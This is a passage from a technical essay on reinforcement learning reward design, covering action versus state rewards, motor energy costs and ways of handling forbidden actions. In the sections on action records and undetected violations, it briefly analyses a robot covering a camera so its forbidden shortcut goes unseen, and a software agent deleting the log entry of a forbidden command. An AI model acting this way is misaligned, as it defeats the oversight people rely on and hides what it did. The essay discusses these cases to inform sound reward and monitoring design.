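- Second order: λ‖aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂‖²
- Third order: λ‖aₜ − 3aₜ₋₁ + 3aₜ₋₂ − aₜ₋₃‖²

The weight λ sets how much smoothness matters relative to the rest of the task. If the commands rise steadily as 0, 1, 2, 3, the first-order penalty penalizes every increase, while the other two penalties are zero. The third-order penalty gave the smoothest commands in all four simulated control tasks. For a simulated running robot, it reduced measured jerkiness by 79%, but the task reward also fell from 1,052 to 725. In a lunar lander simulation, jerkiness fell by 58% and the task reward rose slightly, from 204 to 230. Smoother control also reportedly made the equipment in a model building's heating and cooling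 system switch 60% less often, which is a good reason to want smoothness apart from its effect on the task reward.

Their ranking of the three penalties is less convincing. They gave all three the same weight, λ = 0.1, to make the comparison fair, but if the commands are independent random noise, the third-order penalty is ten times as large as the first-order one, because its squared coefficients sum to 20 rather than 2. They also measured jerkiness with the same third-order differences that the top-ranked penalty targets.

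Permission needs a different kind of memory, because later events can cancel it. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives two similar examples. In one, a robot should earn reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it and hasn't yet received it. In the other, a robot should earn reward for serving food only if it washed its hands and has done nothing to dirty them since. For permission, the designer can add a flag to the state that turns on when the owner agrees and turns off when the robot has used the permission or the owner withdraws it. The flag at most doubles the number of states.

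*Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2012) traces this approach to Bacchus and colleagues, who showed in 1996 how to turn a problem with history-dependent rewards into an ordinary MDP with larger states, without changing the value of any policy.

The difficulty is choosing which parts of the history to record in the state. A designer could record all of it, but *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the number of states can then grow like (|S| + |A|)ᴴ, where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions and H the length of the history. For nine cells, four directions and ten steps, that is 13¹⁰, or about 138 billion, compared with 45 states when the designer records only the last direction. The paper studies the special case of combining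 several objectives with different discount factors, where one extra number per objective is enough.

*Learning Symbolic Representations for Reinforcement Learning of Non-Markovian Behavior* (2023) describes the memory as a set of facts about the history, such as whether the agent took a certain action in the last three steps. The number of possible facts grows double-exponentially with episode length, so someone usually has to pick the relevant ones using knowledge of the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* offers algorithms that learn from experience what to remember, but the agent still has to encounter the rewards often enough to work out which earlier events they depend on.

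### Turning a reward on actions into a reward on states

State augmentation can also remove the action from a reward that depends only on the current state and action. *Making Complex Decisions*, aimacode's online exercises for Russell and Norvig's textbook, includes a problem on converting an MDP with rewards R(s,a) into one with rewards R(s) whose optimal policies correspond exactly to those of the original.

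One solution is to remember the last state and action, and pay the reward one step late.

- Each new state is a triple (s,a,s'), which means that the agent was in s, took action a and is now in s'.
- Taking action b in this new state leads to (s',b,s'') with probability P(s''|s',b), the same as before.
- The reward for being in (s,a,s') is R(s,a)/γ.
- Each original state also gets a starting version, in which nothing has happened yet and the reward is 0.

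A policy for the original problem carries over directly, because the agent can look at the last entry of the triple and do what it would have done there before. The return is also unchanged. In the original problem, the action at step t adds γᵗR(sₜ,aₜ) to the return. In the new problem, the agent gets the reward for that action at step t+1, so it adds

γᵗ⁺¹ × R(sₜ,aₜ)/γ = γᵗR(sₜ,aₜ).

Dividing each term by γ cancels the extra discount from the delay, so the return is the same on every run, not just on average.

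A delivery robot that rams the door and drives on originally earns −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5. In the new problem it gets 0 at the start, −4/0.9 ≈ −4.44 for being past the door after ramming it, and 10/0.9 ≈ 11.11 for being at the desk. Its return is

0 + 0.9 × (−4.44) + 0.81 × 11.11 = −4 + 9 = 5.

A robot that turns the handle earns 9 in both versions. This doesn't contradict the proof that a state reward can't distinguish turning the handle from ramming the door, because that proof relied on both actions leading to the same state. They now lead to different states, "past the door after turning the handle" and "past the door after ramming".

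Ma and Yu (2018), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general version that also covers random rewards. They add the last reward to each new state and show by induction that every run of the original problem has a counterpart with the same probability. Their method therefore preserves the whole distribution of returns, unlike the averaging in the shop example. They did this partly to use an existing formula for the variance of returns, which doesn't work for rewards that depend on the next state.

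With |S| states and |A| actions, the conversion creates at most |S|²|A| triples and |S| starting states, but often far fewer, because most triples can't occur. On a grid of 100 cells with four moves that always succeed, each move from a cell leads to one next cell, so there are 400 triples and 100 starting states, or 500 states in total. If any move could lead to any cell, there would be 40,100. The delivery robot needs only four states if it always starts before the door, because "past the door" splits in two and the others stay as they are.

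The designer can often reduce the number of states further by storing only the reward that the agent has yet to receive. If a single forbidden move gives a reward of -1 and everything else gives 0, each cell needs two versions, for a total of 200 states.

Busa (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Exercises*, solves the exercise differently, by adding an intermediate state to each step. With R(s,a), the robot enters a state called "ramming the door", which always leads to the next ordinary state. Each original step now takes two steps, so the discount factor must be √γ, and the reward in the intermediate state is R(s,a)/√γ. The 100-cell grid then has 500 states, even if the moves are random.

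### Is the distinction only bookkeeping?

These conversions support an objection to the whole idea that some requirements need a reward on actions:

1. A designer can turn any reward on actions into a reward on states without changing the return of any policy.
2. If two descriptions of a task give every policy the same return, the difference between them is only bookkeeping.
3. So it is only bookkeeping whether a reward depends on actions or on states.
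4. So no requirement really needs a reward on actions.

The conversion proves the first premise for designers who can redefine the state, but many can't. They may be using somebody else's simulator, or a learning system that accepts only a fixed list of sensor readings. Abel and colleagues assume that the designer is given an environment with fixed states and actions. A requirement can need a reward on actions under one state description but not under another. The objection shows that a claim that it needs one is incomplete until the designer says what the state contains.

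A designer who can change the state may still have good reason not to. On the grid above, a simple learning algorithm that stores a separate value for each state would have to learn 500 values instead of 100, although the best move still depends only on the current cell. Keeping the original reward on actions avoids this extra work.

The objection also treats two kinds of augmentation as one. When the designer converts the penalty for ramming, the robot doesn't need to observe the added information. Once it has received the penalty, its past ramming doesn't affect its future rewards, so the best next action is the same whether it rammed the door or turned the handle. Smoothness is different because the penalty for the next command depends on the last one. A robot that can't observe its last command may be unable to choose the next command with the smallest penalty. Adding the last command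 to the state gives the robot information it needs, so it is more than a change of notation.

Another problem is that the converted reward works only if the system records the action correctly, which isn't always simple. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026), a football-playing robot's policy outputs 30 commands a second for its forward, sideways and turning speeds. Software then limits the turning speed, blends 65% of the new command with 35% of the last executed one, and blocks movement towards certain boundaries. If the robot was moving forward at speed 1 and the policy outputs a speed of 0, the blending alone gives a speed of 0.35. The system records the executed action separately, and the reward includes a penalty for the size of actions. A designer of such a system has to decide whether to penalise the 0 that the policy output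 or the 0.35 that the robot carried out.

People can usually check a reward on states without knowing what the agent did, but a reward converted from actions to states loses this advantage. An owner can see a dent in the door without knowing how it got there, but nobody can check for "past the door after ramming" without a record of the ramming. If that record is a log file, a software agent with permission to edit it could run a forbidden command and delete the entry. The original reward on actions needs a reliable record too, so this isn't a reason to prefer it to the converted version.

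The fourth step of the argument doesn't follow in any case. The converted reward of −4.44 still depends on the action, which is now part of the state. If the designer removes the action from the state, the reward can no longer distinguish ramming the door from turning the handle. A designer who wants quiet doors therefore has to supply information about the action, though the choice between R(s,a) and a reward on the enlarged state may be only a matter of notation.

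### The same dispute in ethics

Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its outcome is. This view seems to permit breaking a promise whenever doing so has slightly better effects. Some philosophers reply by counting the act as part of its own outcome, so that breaking a promise makes the outcome worse. This is called consequentializing. In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Douglas Portmore describes a general method, which takes whatever is relevant to an act's rightness under a rival theory and uses it to rank outcomes instead. Portmore argues that this works for any plausible rival theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, some philosophers conclude that the original theory and the rewritten one differ only in notation, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.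 Others don't claim this and rewrite a theory only to apply decision theory to it, much as Ma and Yu converted rewards to use a formula.

In *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, Muñoz (2020) argues that consequentializing undermines the reason for being a consequentialist. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a man off a bridge into its path. Pushing him leads to fewer deaths, so a consequentialist who wants to call it wrong must say the act is bad in itself. But Muñoz argues that consequentialism is compelling only if acting is just producing an outcome, and that someone who treats killing as worse than letting people die, whatever the effects, has given up that view. The argument also applies to rewards. One reason to reward only outcomes is that it leaves the agent free to find a better method than the designer had in mind. A penalty for being "past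 the door after ramming" restricts the robot's methods as much as a penalty for ramming, so the designer can't defend it by saying that it concerns only outcomes.

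## Control and energy costs

The most common reward on actions is the control cost, a penalty on the size or effort of an action. Designers use it because a machine's position doesn't show all the effects of its movements. A four-legged robot can cross a room by walking or by flailing and end up in the same place, but flailing drains the battery, heats the motors, wears out the gears and would bother anyone else in the room.

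These costs can decide whether a robot is usable. *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (Peri, Perincherry et al., 2025) notes that the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog, typically lasts one to four hours on a charge at low speed and takes one to two hours to recharge. Heat can stop a robot much sooner. *Olaf* (2025) describes a robot version of an animated snowman. When its builders trained it without a penalty for heat, one neck motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds as the robot looked up and slowly turned its head, and they had to stop the test to protect the motor.

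### One motor

The simplest example has a machine at position x that should stay near 0. On each step it chooses a movement u, which takes it to

x' = x + u

and it pays a cost of x² + ρu². The first part charges for being away from 0 and the second for effort, with ρ setting how much effort matters. Minimizing this cost is the same as maximizing a reward of −x² − ρu². Engineers call such problems linear-quadratic, because the next position is a linear function of x and u while the cost is quadratic. There is no need for a discount factor here, since the machine soon settles near 0 and the total cost stays finite.

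To find the best policy, suppose that the lowest possible total cost from position x is Px² for some number P. Then

Px² = the minimum over u of [x² + ρu² + P(x + u)²].

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives ρu + P(x + u) = 0, so u = −Px/(ρ + P). Putting this back into the equation gives P = 1 + ρP/(ρ + P), which simplifies to P² = P + ρ. The positive solution is

P = (1 + √(1 + 4ρ))/2.

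Since ρ + P = P², the best action is u = −x/P. The table shows what happens if the machine starts at 12.

| ρ | P | Best action | Positions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −x | 12, 0, 0, 0, … | 144 |
| 2 | 2 | −x/2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, … | 288 |
| 6 | 3 | −x/3 | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6, … | 432 |

If effort is not penalized, the machine jumps straight to 0. With ρ = 2, that jump would cost 144 + 2 × 144 = 432, so it is better to halve the distance on each step, for a total cost of 288.

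Suppose a designer wants the machine to halve its distance but uses only a state reward. Since the machine can jump to any position from anywhere, halving is the only optimal policy only if, from each position x, x/2 has a higher value V than every other position. Starting from 12, this requires V(6) > V(3), but starting from 6, it requires V(3) > V(6). No state reward, however complicated, can satisfy both. Under a state reward, the best next position is the same from everywhere, so jumping straight there is optimal.

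Limiting the motor's strength doesn't help. Even if u must lie between −1 and 1, the machine can reach both 0.5 and 0.4 from either position 1 or position 0.8. Halving then requires V(0.5) > V(0.4) when it starts from 1, and V(0.4) > V(0.5) when it starts from 0.8.

A state-pair reward works here because u = x' − x, so the positions before and after a step determine the action exactly. The designer can write the reward as −x² − ρ(x' − x)², and this example doesn't strictly need a reward on actions.

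### Two motors

It does need one if the machine has a second motor:

x' = x + u₁ + u₂

Suppose the first motor uses 3u₁² of energy and the second uses 6u₂². To get from 12 to 6, the machine can use −4 and −2, −6 and 0, or −106 and +100, with the motors working against each other in the last case. All three reach the same position, so by the argument about the handle and the ram, they score equally under every state reward and every state-pair reward. Only a penalty on the actions can determine how the motors divide the work.

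With the charge 3u₁² + 6u₂², the cheapest way to make a given total movement u is for the first motor to do two thirds of it and the second one third. The cost is then

3(2u/3)² + 6(u/3)² = 2u²

which is the one-motor problem with ρ = 2. The machine still halves its distance on each step. From 12 it uses −4 and −2, for an energy cost of 48 + 24 = 72.

Many designers would penalize the size of the whole command, with the same weight on both motors. A penalty of 4(u₁² + u₂²) leads to an even split and also comes to 2u², so the machine moves exactly as before. But each motor now contributes −3, which uses 27 + 54 = 81 units of energy instead of 72. Because the motion is unchanged, watching the machine would not reveal the wasted energy.

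In *Learning Energy-Efficient Air-Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain*, Li, Bhimwal and colleagues (2026) trained DoubleBee, a robot that balances on two wheels and has tilting propellers to help it up steps. They point out that a penalty on the size of the command treats the wheels and propellers alike, although they use very different amounts of power. They therefore measured the motors' power draw and penalized the estimated energy use. The robot learned to use little thrust on flat ground and more while crossing an edge. On 6 cm steps in simulation, it drew 286 watts on average, compared with 391 for the best policy with constant thrust, and it cleared about 1.8 times as many steps.

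Their estimate calculates wheel power from the commanded speed, so it misses the extra current that a stalled wheel draws. The real robot used the most energy, 1,788 joules, in a run where it got jammed. Successful climbs averaged 823 joules.

A designer can also add the hidden cost to the state, as with the battery's charge meter. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) gives the policy each motor's temperature and penalizes heating a motor too fast. The permitted heating rate is proportional to how far the motor is below its temperature limit, so a motor 40 degrees below the limit may heat up four times as fast as one 10 degrees below. A torque penalty can't make this distinction, because the same torque incurs the same penalty whether the motor is cold or about to overheat.

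*Olaf* also used a thermal penalty. With it, the neck motor heated up much more slowly, and the head followed its commands only slightly less accurately. As the motor approached 80 °C, the robot lowered its head towards a level position.

### How the shape of the cost affects behaviour

The one-motor example used a quadratic cost, but a designer could also penalize the absolute size of the command. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) compare the effects of the two costs in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* They assume that a motor's force a lies between −1 and 1, that its effect on the machine's motion is proportional to a, and that the rest of the reward depends only on the state.

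Let k be the future reward that each extra unit of force would add at a given moment. The best force a maximizes ka − c(a), where c(a) is the control cost.

- With no cost, the best force is 1 if k is positive and −1 if k is negative, however small k is. Engineers call this bang-bang control.
- With c(a) = |a|, the best force is 0 if k is between −1 and 1, and full force otherwise.
- With c(a) = a², the best force is k/2, up to the motor's limit.

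| Control cost | k = 0.6 | k = 1.4 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| \|a\| | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a² | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

A designer who wants gentle corrections should use a quadratic cost. An absolute-value cost suits a system such as a spacecraft thruster, where fuel matters and partial thrust has no advantage.

Seyde and colleagues then tested whether learning algorithms behave like this. They trained policies with four algorithms (PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2) on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated machines that includes a two-legged walker and a pole hinged to a cart. Normally a policy draws each motor command from a bell curve and can choose any force. They replaced the bell curve with a weighted coin flip between full force in one direction and full force in the other.

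The restricted policies generally did about as well as the normal ones. This is less surprising given that six of the eight tasks had no control cost. The normal policies often chose extreme actions anyway, especially on the tasks with a walker, a four-legged robot, and a finger that spins an object. The reward for swinging up the pole includes a control cost, and on that task the normal policy used full force to get the pole up and then almost none to keep it balanced.

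Adding penalties to the walker and the four-legged robot made their commands smaller and smoother, but only slightly improved how well they handled problems such as noisy or delayed sensors. The four-legged robot also scored lower on its original task. The original reward didn't count gentle movement, so a robot that gives up some speed to move gently has to score lower. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the designer wanted gentle movement or only speed.

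### The weight as an exchange rate

The weight on a control cost sets how much effort counts relative to everything else in the reward. Gymnasium, a widely used library of test problems, has several simulated creatures that are rewarded for moving forward. In the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, the reward on each step is the forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared motor commands. The creature has six motors with commands between −1 and 1, so using full force on all of them reduces the reward by 0.6. Full force is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the creature at least 0.6 metres per second faster than doing nothing.

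A variant, the Farama Foundation's *MO-HalfCheetah*, returns speed and control cost as two separate rewards. Weighting them by 1 and 0.1 recovers the standard task, and users can choose other weights to penalize effort more or less.

The exchange rates in Gymnasium vary widely. The table applies the same calculation to the four-legged Ant, using the Farama Foundation's weight, and to three more creatures, using the foundation's *Hopper*, *Swimmer* and *MO-Humanoid*.

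| Task | Motors | Weight on squared commands | Cost of full force, per step | Speed worth the same (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Half Cheetah | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Humanoid | 17 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Hopper | 3 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Swimmer | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

(The Humanoid's commands only go up to 0.4, and its speed has a weight of 1.25.)

The control cost is negligible for the Hopper and the Swimmer, but it matters a lot for the Ant. The Ant also earns 1 on every step for staying upright, even if it stands still. Using every motor at half force incurs a control cost of 1 per step, so, ignoring a small penalty for contact forces, the Ant must move faster than 1 metre per second to earn more than it would by standing still. None of the control-cost weights is an estimate of the real cost of energy. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo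 v5 Environments* describes the default robot models, which date from around 2012, as unrealistic.

If the weight is too high, the agent may become sluggish, or stop moving entirely if small efforts achieve nothing. The machine in the one-motor example never stops moving, because a quadratic cost barely penalizes very small movements and each one still brings the machine a little closer to 0. Even with ρ = 9,900, P is 100 and the machine covers 1% of the remaining distance on each step.

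Small efforts are often useless. In the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous*, a weak car in a valley has to build up speed by rocking back and forth before it can climb a hill. It earns 100 for reaching the top and loses 0.1a² on each step, where a is the force applied. In a simpler version, the only way up takes 80 steps at full force (|a| = 1), and the penalty is wa² instead of 0.1a². Without discounting, climbing the hill earns 100 − 80w and standing still earns 0.

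- With w = 0.1, climbing earns 92.
- With w = 1.25, climbing earns 0, the same as standing still.
- With w = 2, climbing earns −60, so the optimal policy is to stay in the valley.

Only the ratio of the two rewards matters, so raising the reward for reaching the top to 200 would make climbing worthwhile again at w = 2.

The real Mountain Car task doesn't have this problem. An attempt lasts at most 999 steps, so the control cost can't exceed 99.9, and without discounting, every attempt that reaches the top scores higher than standing still. Agents still get stuck, because until they first reach the top, they have only learned that moving lowers their reward. The older wiki page *MountainCarContinuous v0* warns that an agent that doesn't find the top soon enough learns that it is better not to move.

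Seyde and colleagues produced the same effect on purpose. They changed three tasks so that the agent earned nothing until it was doing fairly well, and then added a control cost. Normal policies got returns of 0. Policies that could use only full force solved the tasks, because they couldn't reduce that cost by standing still. Standing still was the easiest policy to learn but not the best one, since full force subtracted 0.5 per step while success added up to 1.

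A designer whose robot doesn't move therefore has to find out why. If standing still is optimal, the weight on the control cost is too high or the reward for the task is too low. If the robot just hasn't learned anything better, the designer can leave out the control cost until it has. Li and colleagues trained DoubleBee without an energy penalty until it could climb, then added the penalty. The Farama Foundation similarly recommends starting with a weight of 0 when trying out a new robot and increasing it as needed.

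Li and colleagues also measured the trade-off directly. They took one copy of the policy that could already climb, continued its training with five different energy weights, and tested the results on 6 cm steps. Three of the five are enough to show the pattern:

| Energy weight | Attempts that cleared a step | Energy used when clearing exactly one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.6% | 740 J |
| 4 | 39.8% | 658 J |
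| 8 | 11.8% | 505 J |

They compared energy only between attempts that climbed the same number of steps, since a robot that never climbs would otherwise look very efficient. They chose a penalty weight of 4 for the real robot. Compared with no penalty, this uses 11% less energy per climb but results in about a quarter fewer successful attempts, which seems like a poor trade-off if the robot's main job is to get up the stairs. They trained each version only once, so the exact figures could change with another run. A designer who knows how much energy is available, but not how many failed climbs to accept for each joule saved, may find it easier to set an energy limit than a penalty weight.

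### Recent robots and how their designers set the weights

Designers of walking robots still use hand-set weights, usually on both torque and changes in the command. The reward tables in *Bridging the Gap* (2026), *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) and *HLO-AMP* (2026) are typical. The first two are for robots that walk at a commanded speed, and the third is for one that also handles objects.

| Source | Weight on changes in the command | Weight on torque | Weight on the main task |
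|---|---|---|---|
| *Bridging the Gap* (Unitree robot dogs) | 0.01 | 0.0002, squared torque | 1.5 |
| *Isaac Sim-to-Real* | 1.5 | 0.0005 | 5 |
| *HLO-AMP* | 0.10 and 0.25, for two levels of control | 0.0005, squared torque | 10 |

Even a small weight on torque can produce a significant penalty, because torque in newton metres can be a large number and squaring makes it larger. In *Bridging the Gap*, a torque of 20 on a single joint adds a penalty of 20² × 0.0002 = 0.08, or about 5% of the maximum reward for matching the commanded forward speed. *HLO-AMP* adds a separate penalty, with a weight of 1, for pushing a motor to its torque limit.

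A weight that suits one robot may not suit another. *Bridging the Gap* uses the same weights for three models of robot dog, but for a humanoid it reduces the weight on knee and ankle torque to 0.00000015, less than a thousandth of the value for the dogs. The humanoid probably needs larger torques, which would explain part of the difference. In the Farama Foundation's examples of loading realistic robots into the Ant task, the control cost has a weight of 0.001 for ANYmal, a large four-legged robot, and 0.05 for the smaller Unitree Go1.

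The right weight can also depend on the task. When Peri and colleagues trained a simulated dog to run, weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01 on torque gave similar task rewards, but at 0.1 the dog crawled instead of running. The same weight worked well for walking.

Designers don't agree on how to measure effort either. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, penalize mechanical power, which is torque multiplied by joint speed. Peri and colleagues object that this underestimates the current a motor draws when it pushes hard without moving much, as when a robot holds a crouch. They add up the absolute torques instead, because current is proportional to torque. They acknowledge that this ignores differences between motors, which is the mistake from the two-motor example, but a designer who knows the differences can include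 them.

The energy penalty can be built from physics instead of tuned. *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) uses a reward with only four terms, one of which calculates the electrical and mechanical losses in the motors. It reports a 32% reduction in ANYmal's cost of transport, the energy it uses to move a unit of its weight a unit of distance, compared with earlier methods. A physical model sets the relative penalties for different kinds of effort, such as effort by one motor rather than another, but designers still have to choose how heavily to weight energy use against walking well.

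*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) adjusts the weights automatically during training to keep a robot's tilt and other measures within bounds. Peri and colleagues remove the weight and rank the task above saving energy, so the robot saves energy only where this doesn't interfere with the task. At each training step, their method calculates two changes to the policy, one that would improve the task reward and one that would save energy. It then removes from the second change any part that lies along the direction of the first. If the task change is (3, 0) and the energy change is (−1, 2), the method drops the −1, which would undo some of the progress on the task, and keeps (0, 2). For small enough changes, what remains has almost no effect on the task reward.

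In simulation, this method reduced energy use by 64% on average compared with no energy penalty, with similar task performance. Peri and colleagues also tested it on a real Go2 robot. A policy trained with no energy penalty took such large jumps that it couldn't complete a 12-foot walk. The policy trained with the new method completed the walk and drew about 20% less current than one trained with a carefully tuned energy-penalty weight, although the two did about equally well at standing.

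The ranking protects only what the task reward measures. The Go2 in these tests also had a reward for moving like the manufacturer's controller. In earlier experiments without that reward, one policy saved torque by walking on two legs and dragging the other two.

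## Forbidden actions: penalties, removed actions and constraints

A designer who puts a weight on motor effort accepts that the robot will use some effort, and the weight determines how much. But the building's owner may want the robot never to ram a door, however late the parcel is. The designer can penalise ramming, remove it from the robot's available actions, or limit how often it may happen. All three often lead to the same behaviour, but they differ when the forbidden action becomes very useful or when nobody can tell in time whether the robot is taking it.

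### A penalty is a price

Suppose a delivery is worth 10 and a forbidden shortcut earns that 10 on the first step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a permitted route that earns it on the third step is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. The shortcut is worth 1.9 more, so a penalty of 2 deters the robot. If the permitted route earns the 10 only on the twentieth step, it is worth 0.9¹⁹ × 10 = 1.35, and the penalty has to exceed 8.65. A designer who tests a penalty of 2 in a building with short corridors will therefore see the robot avoid the shortcut, but in a building with long corridors the robot will maximize its return by taking it.

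If there is no permitted route, the robot takes the shortcut when the penalty is below 10 and does nothing when it is above 10. Doing nothing may suit the owner if the robot is carrying a parcel, but perhaps not if it is carrying a defibrillator.

A penalty above 10 is always enough in this example because the robot can never gain more than 10 from a violation. But that bound depends on the rest of the reward. Suppose the designer sets the penalty at 12, and a colleague later doubles the delivery reward to 20. The shortcut is now worth 20 − 12 = 8 and the twenty-step route 2.7, so the robot starts taking the shortcut again. The reward of 0 for approved actions and −1 for all others avoids this problem only because it includes no task reward that could outweigh the −1.

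### Violations that nobody sees

A penalty deters less if people detect only some of the violations. With a penalty P and a probability q of detection, the expected penalty is qP. If a camera catches one shortcut in ten, the penalty has to exceed 19 to make a three-step permitted route the better choice, and 86.5 for a twenty-step route. Delay also weakens the penalty, because of discounting. If a caretaker always finds the damage, but only ten steps later, the penalty counts for about 35% of its size, and the twenty-step route requires a penalty of about 25.

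Increasing the penalty can restore its expected value, but the robot still has to experience the penalty to learn from it. If the camera catches one shortcut in a hundred, a robot that takes the shortcut 50 times during training has a 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% chance of never being penalized, in which case its experience gives it no reason to avoid the shortcut.

Detection may also depend on what the robot does. Suppose it can use one step to cover the camera, after which nobody can detect the shortcut. It then receives the reward of 10 one step later, which is worth 9, more than the three-step route. With a penalty of 100 and a 10% chance of detection, taking the shortcut in view of the camera is worth 0, so the best policy is to cover the camera first. Raising the penalty to 1,000 doesn't help, since a robot that covers the camera never incurs it. The designer would have to forbid covering the camera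 too, or put the camera out of reach.

### Taking the action away

The designer can instead remove the shortcut from the list of available actions. The robot then takes the permitted route, however long it is, and stays put if there isn't one. The designer doesn't have to estimate how bad a violation would be.

Removing an action also requires no reward on actions. Turning the handle and ramming the door earn the same under every state reward, but if ramming isn't available, turning the handle is the only choice left. A designer limited to state rewards can therefore still prevent ramming if they control which actions the robot can choose.

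The usual way to remove an action is action masking. A neural network assigns each action a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Four actions with equal scores get 25% each. To forbid one, the designer replaces its score with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before the conversion. Its probability drops to practically zero, and the other three get about 33% each.

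*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compared masking with penalties in a simple strategy game, where an agent had to select a worker and make it harvest resources. Most selections are invalid, because most squares of the map contain no unit that the agent controls. A random selection is valid 12.5% of the time on a 4 × 4 map, but only 0.35% on a 24 × 24 map. The table shows the average score per game near the end of training, over four runs.

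| Map | Penalty of 0.01 | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 1 | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 16 × 16 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 40 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 40 |

On the smallest map, the agent with the largest penalty learned to make no invalid selections and to harvest nothing, much like the car that learns to stay in the valley. Setting a very large penalty as a precaution may therefore prevent an agent from ever learning the task.

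One weakness of masking is that the agent learns nothing about the masked action. Policy-gradient methods raise the scores of actions that turned out well and lower the scores of those that turned out badly. A masked action has a probability of zero, so its score doesn't change. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out the odd consequence that training lowers the score of a valid action that led to a poor result but leaves an invalid action's score unchanged.

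Huang and Ontañón tested agents with the mask removed after training. On the largest map, the score fell from 40 to about 17, and the agent made about 150 invalid selections in a game of at most 200 steps. An invalid selection in this game only wastes a turn, but a robot trained with "ram the door" masked could ram doors if the mask were removed, so the mask has to stay on for as long as the robot is in use.

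### Supervisors and forbidden sequences

Some rules forbid sequences of actions. A warehouse with one-way traffic, for example, might forbid two right turns in a row because they make a U-turn. Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints*, handle such rules with a supervisor, an idea from control theory. The supervisor is a separate program that tracks past actions and disables any action that would complete a forbidden sequence. The agent chooses among the remaining actions. For the U-turn rule, the supervisor only has to store whether the last action was a right turn. A designer would add the same information to the state to penalize U-turns.

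A supervisor can't enforce every rule, because some events are outside its control. In one example, a robot carries items to a shelf that holds one item, and a second robot takes them from the shelf to a machine. The first robot may put an item on the shelf only when the shelf is empty, and must deliver each item within five steps of picking it up. Suppose it picks up an item while the shelf is full, on the assumption that the second robot is about to clear it, and the second robot then breaks down. The first robot can't deliver the item now without breaking the first rule, and will break the second if it waits too long, so disabling actions at this point doesn't help.

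A supervisor can enforce a rule exactly when no uncontrollable event can turn a permitted history into a forbidden one, a condition Raman and colleagues take from control theory. A designer can check this before any training. If the condition fails, the theory also gives the least restrictive of the stricter rules that a supervisor can enforce. In this case, the first robot shouldn't pick anything up unless the shelf is empty. If the robot were given penalties instead, it could respond to the second robot's breakdown by committing the violation with the smaller penalty, but it might also get into that position more often.

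### Acts that nobody can recognise in advance

Removing an action works only if the designer can recognise the forbidden act before it happens. "Ram the door" is easy to remove when it is one item in the list of actions, but not when the actions are motor voltages, because the same voltage that drives the robot into a door also drives it down an empty corridor. The supervisor would need to predict where the robot will be a moment later and how fast it will be going.

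Software has a similar problem. A designer can disable the command that deletes files, but an agent that can write programs may still write one that deletes them. To block false statements, a supervisor would have to know in advance the truth about everything the agent might mention.

A penalty requires less advance knowledge, because it can be applied after somebody has worked out what happened. The caretaker can penalize the robot for a dent without knowing in advance which sequence of voltages would cause it. But the robot has to commit some violations, at least in training, before it can learn to avoid them.

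### Limits on how often

The designer can also leave the action available and cap its use. A constrained MDP has one reward to maximize and one or more costs, each with its own limit. Write J_R(π) for the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) for its expected total cost, discounted in the same way. With a limit d, the problem is to

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Suppose each use of the shortcut has a cost of 1 and the expected cost per trip is limited to 0.1. If the permitted route takes three steps, the best policy uses the shortcut on one trip in ten, for an expected return of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 8.29. The limit stays at one trip in ten even if the permitted route becomes much longer, whereas with a fixed penalty the robot may switch from never taking the shortcut to always taking it.

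| Rule | Permitted route takes 3 steps | Permitted route takes 20 steps | No permitted route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 5 | Permitted route | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| Penalty of 12 | Permitted route | Permitted route | Stays put |
| Shortcut removed | Permitted route | Permitted route | Stays put |
| Shortcut on at most 10% of trips | Shortcut on 10% of trips | Shortcut on 10% of trips | Shortcut on 10%, otherwise stays put |

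A limit applies to an average, so unless it is zero, it doesn't rule out a violation on any particular trip. Like a penalty, it also requires information about actions. To limit ramming, the designer needs a cost on actions or a state that records the ramming.

The usual way to train an agent under such a limit is to use a penalty whose size changes during training. The agent maximizes

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

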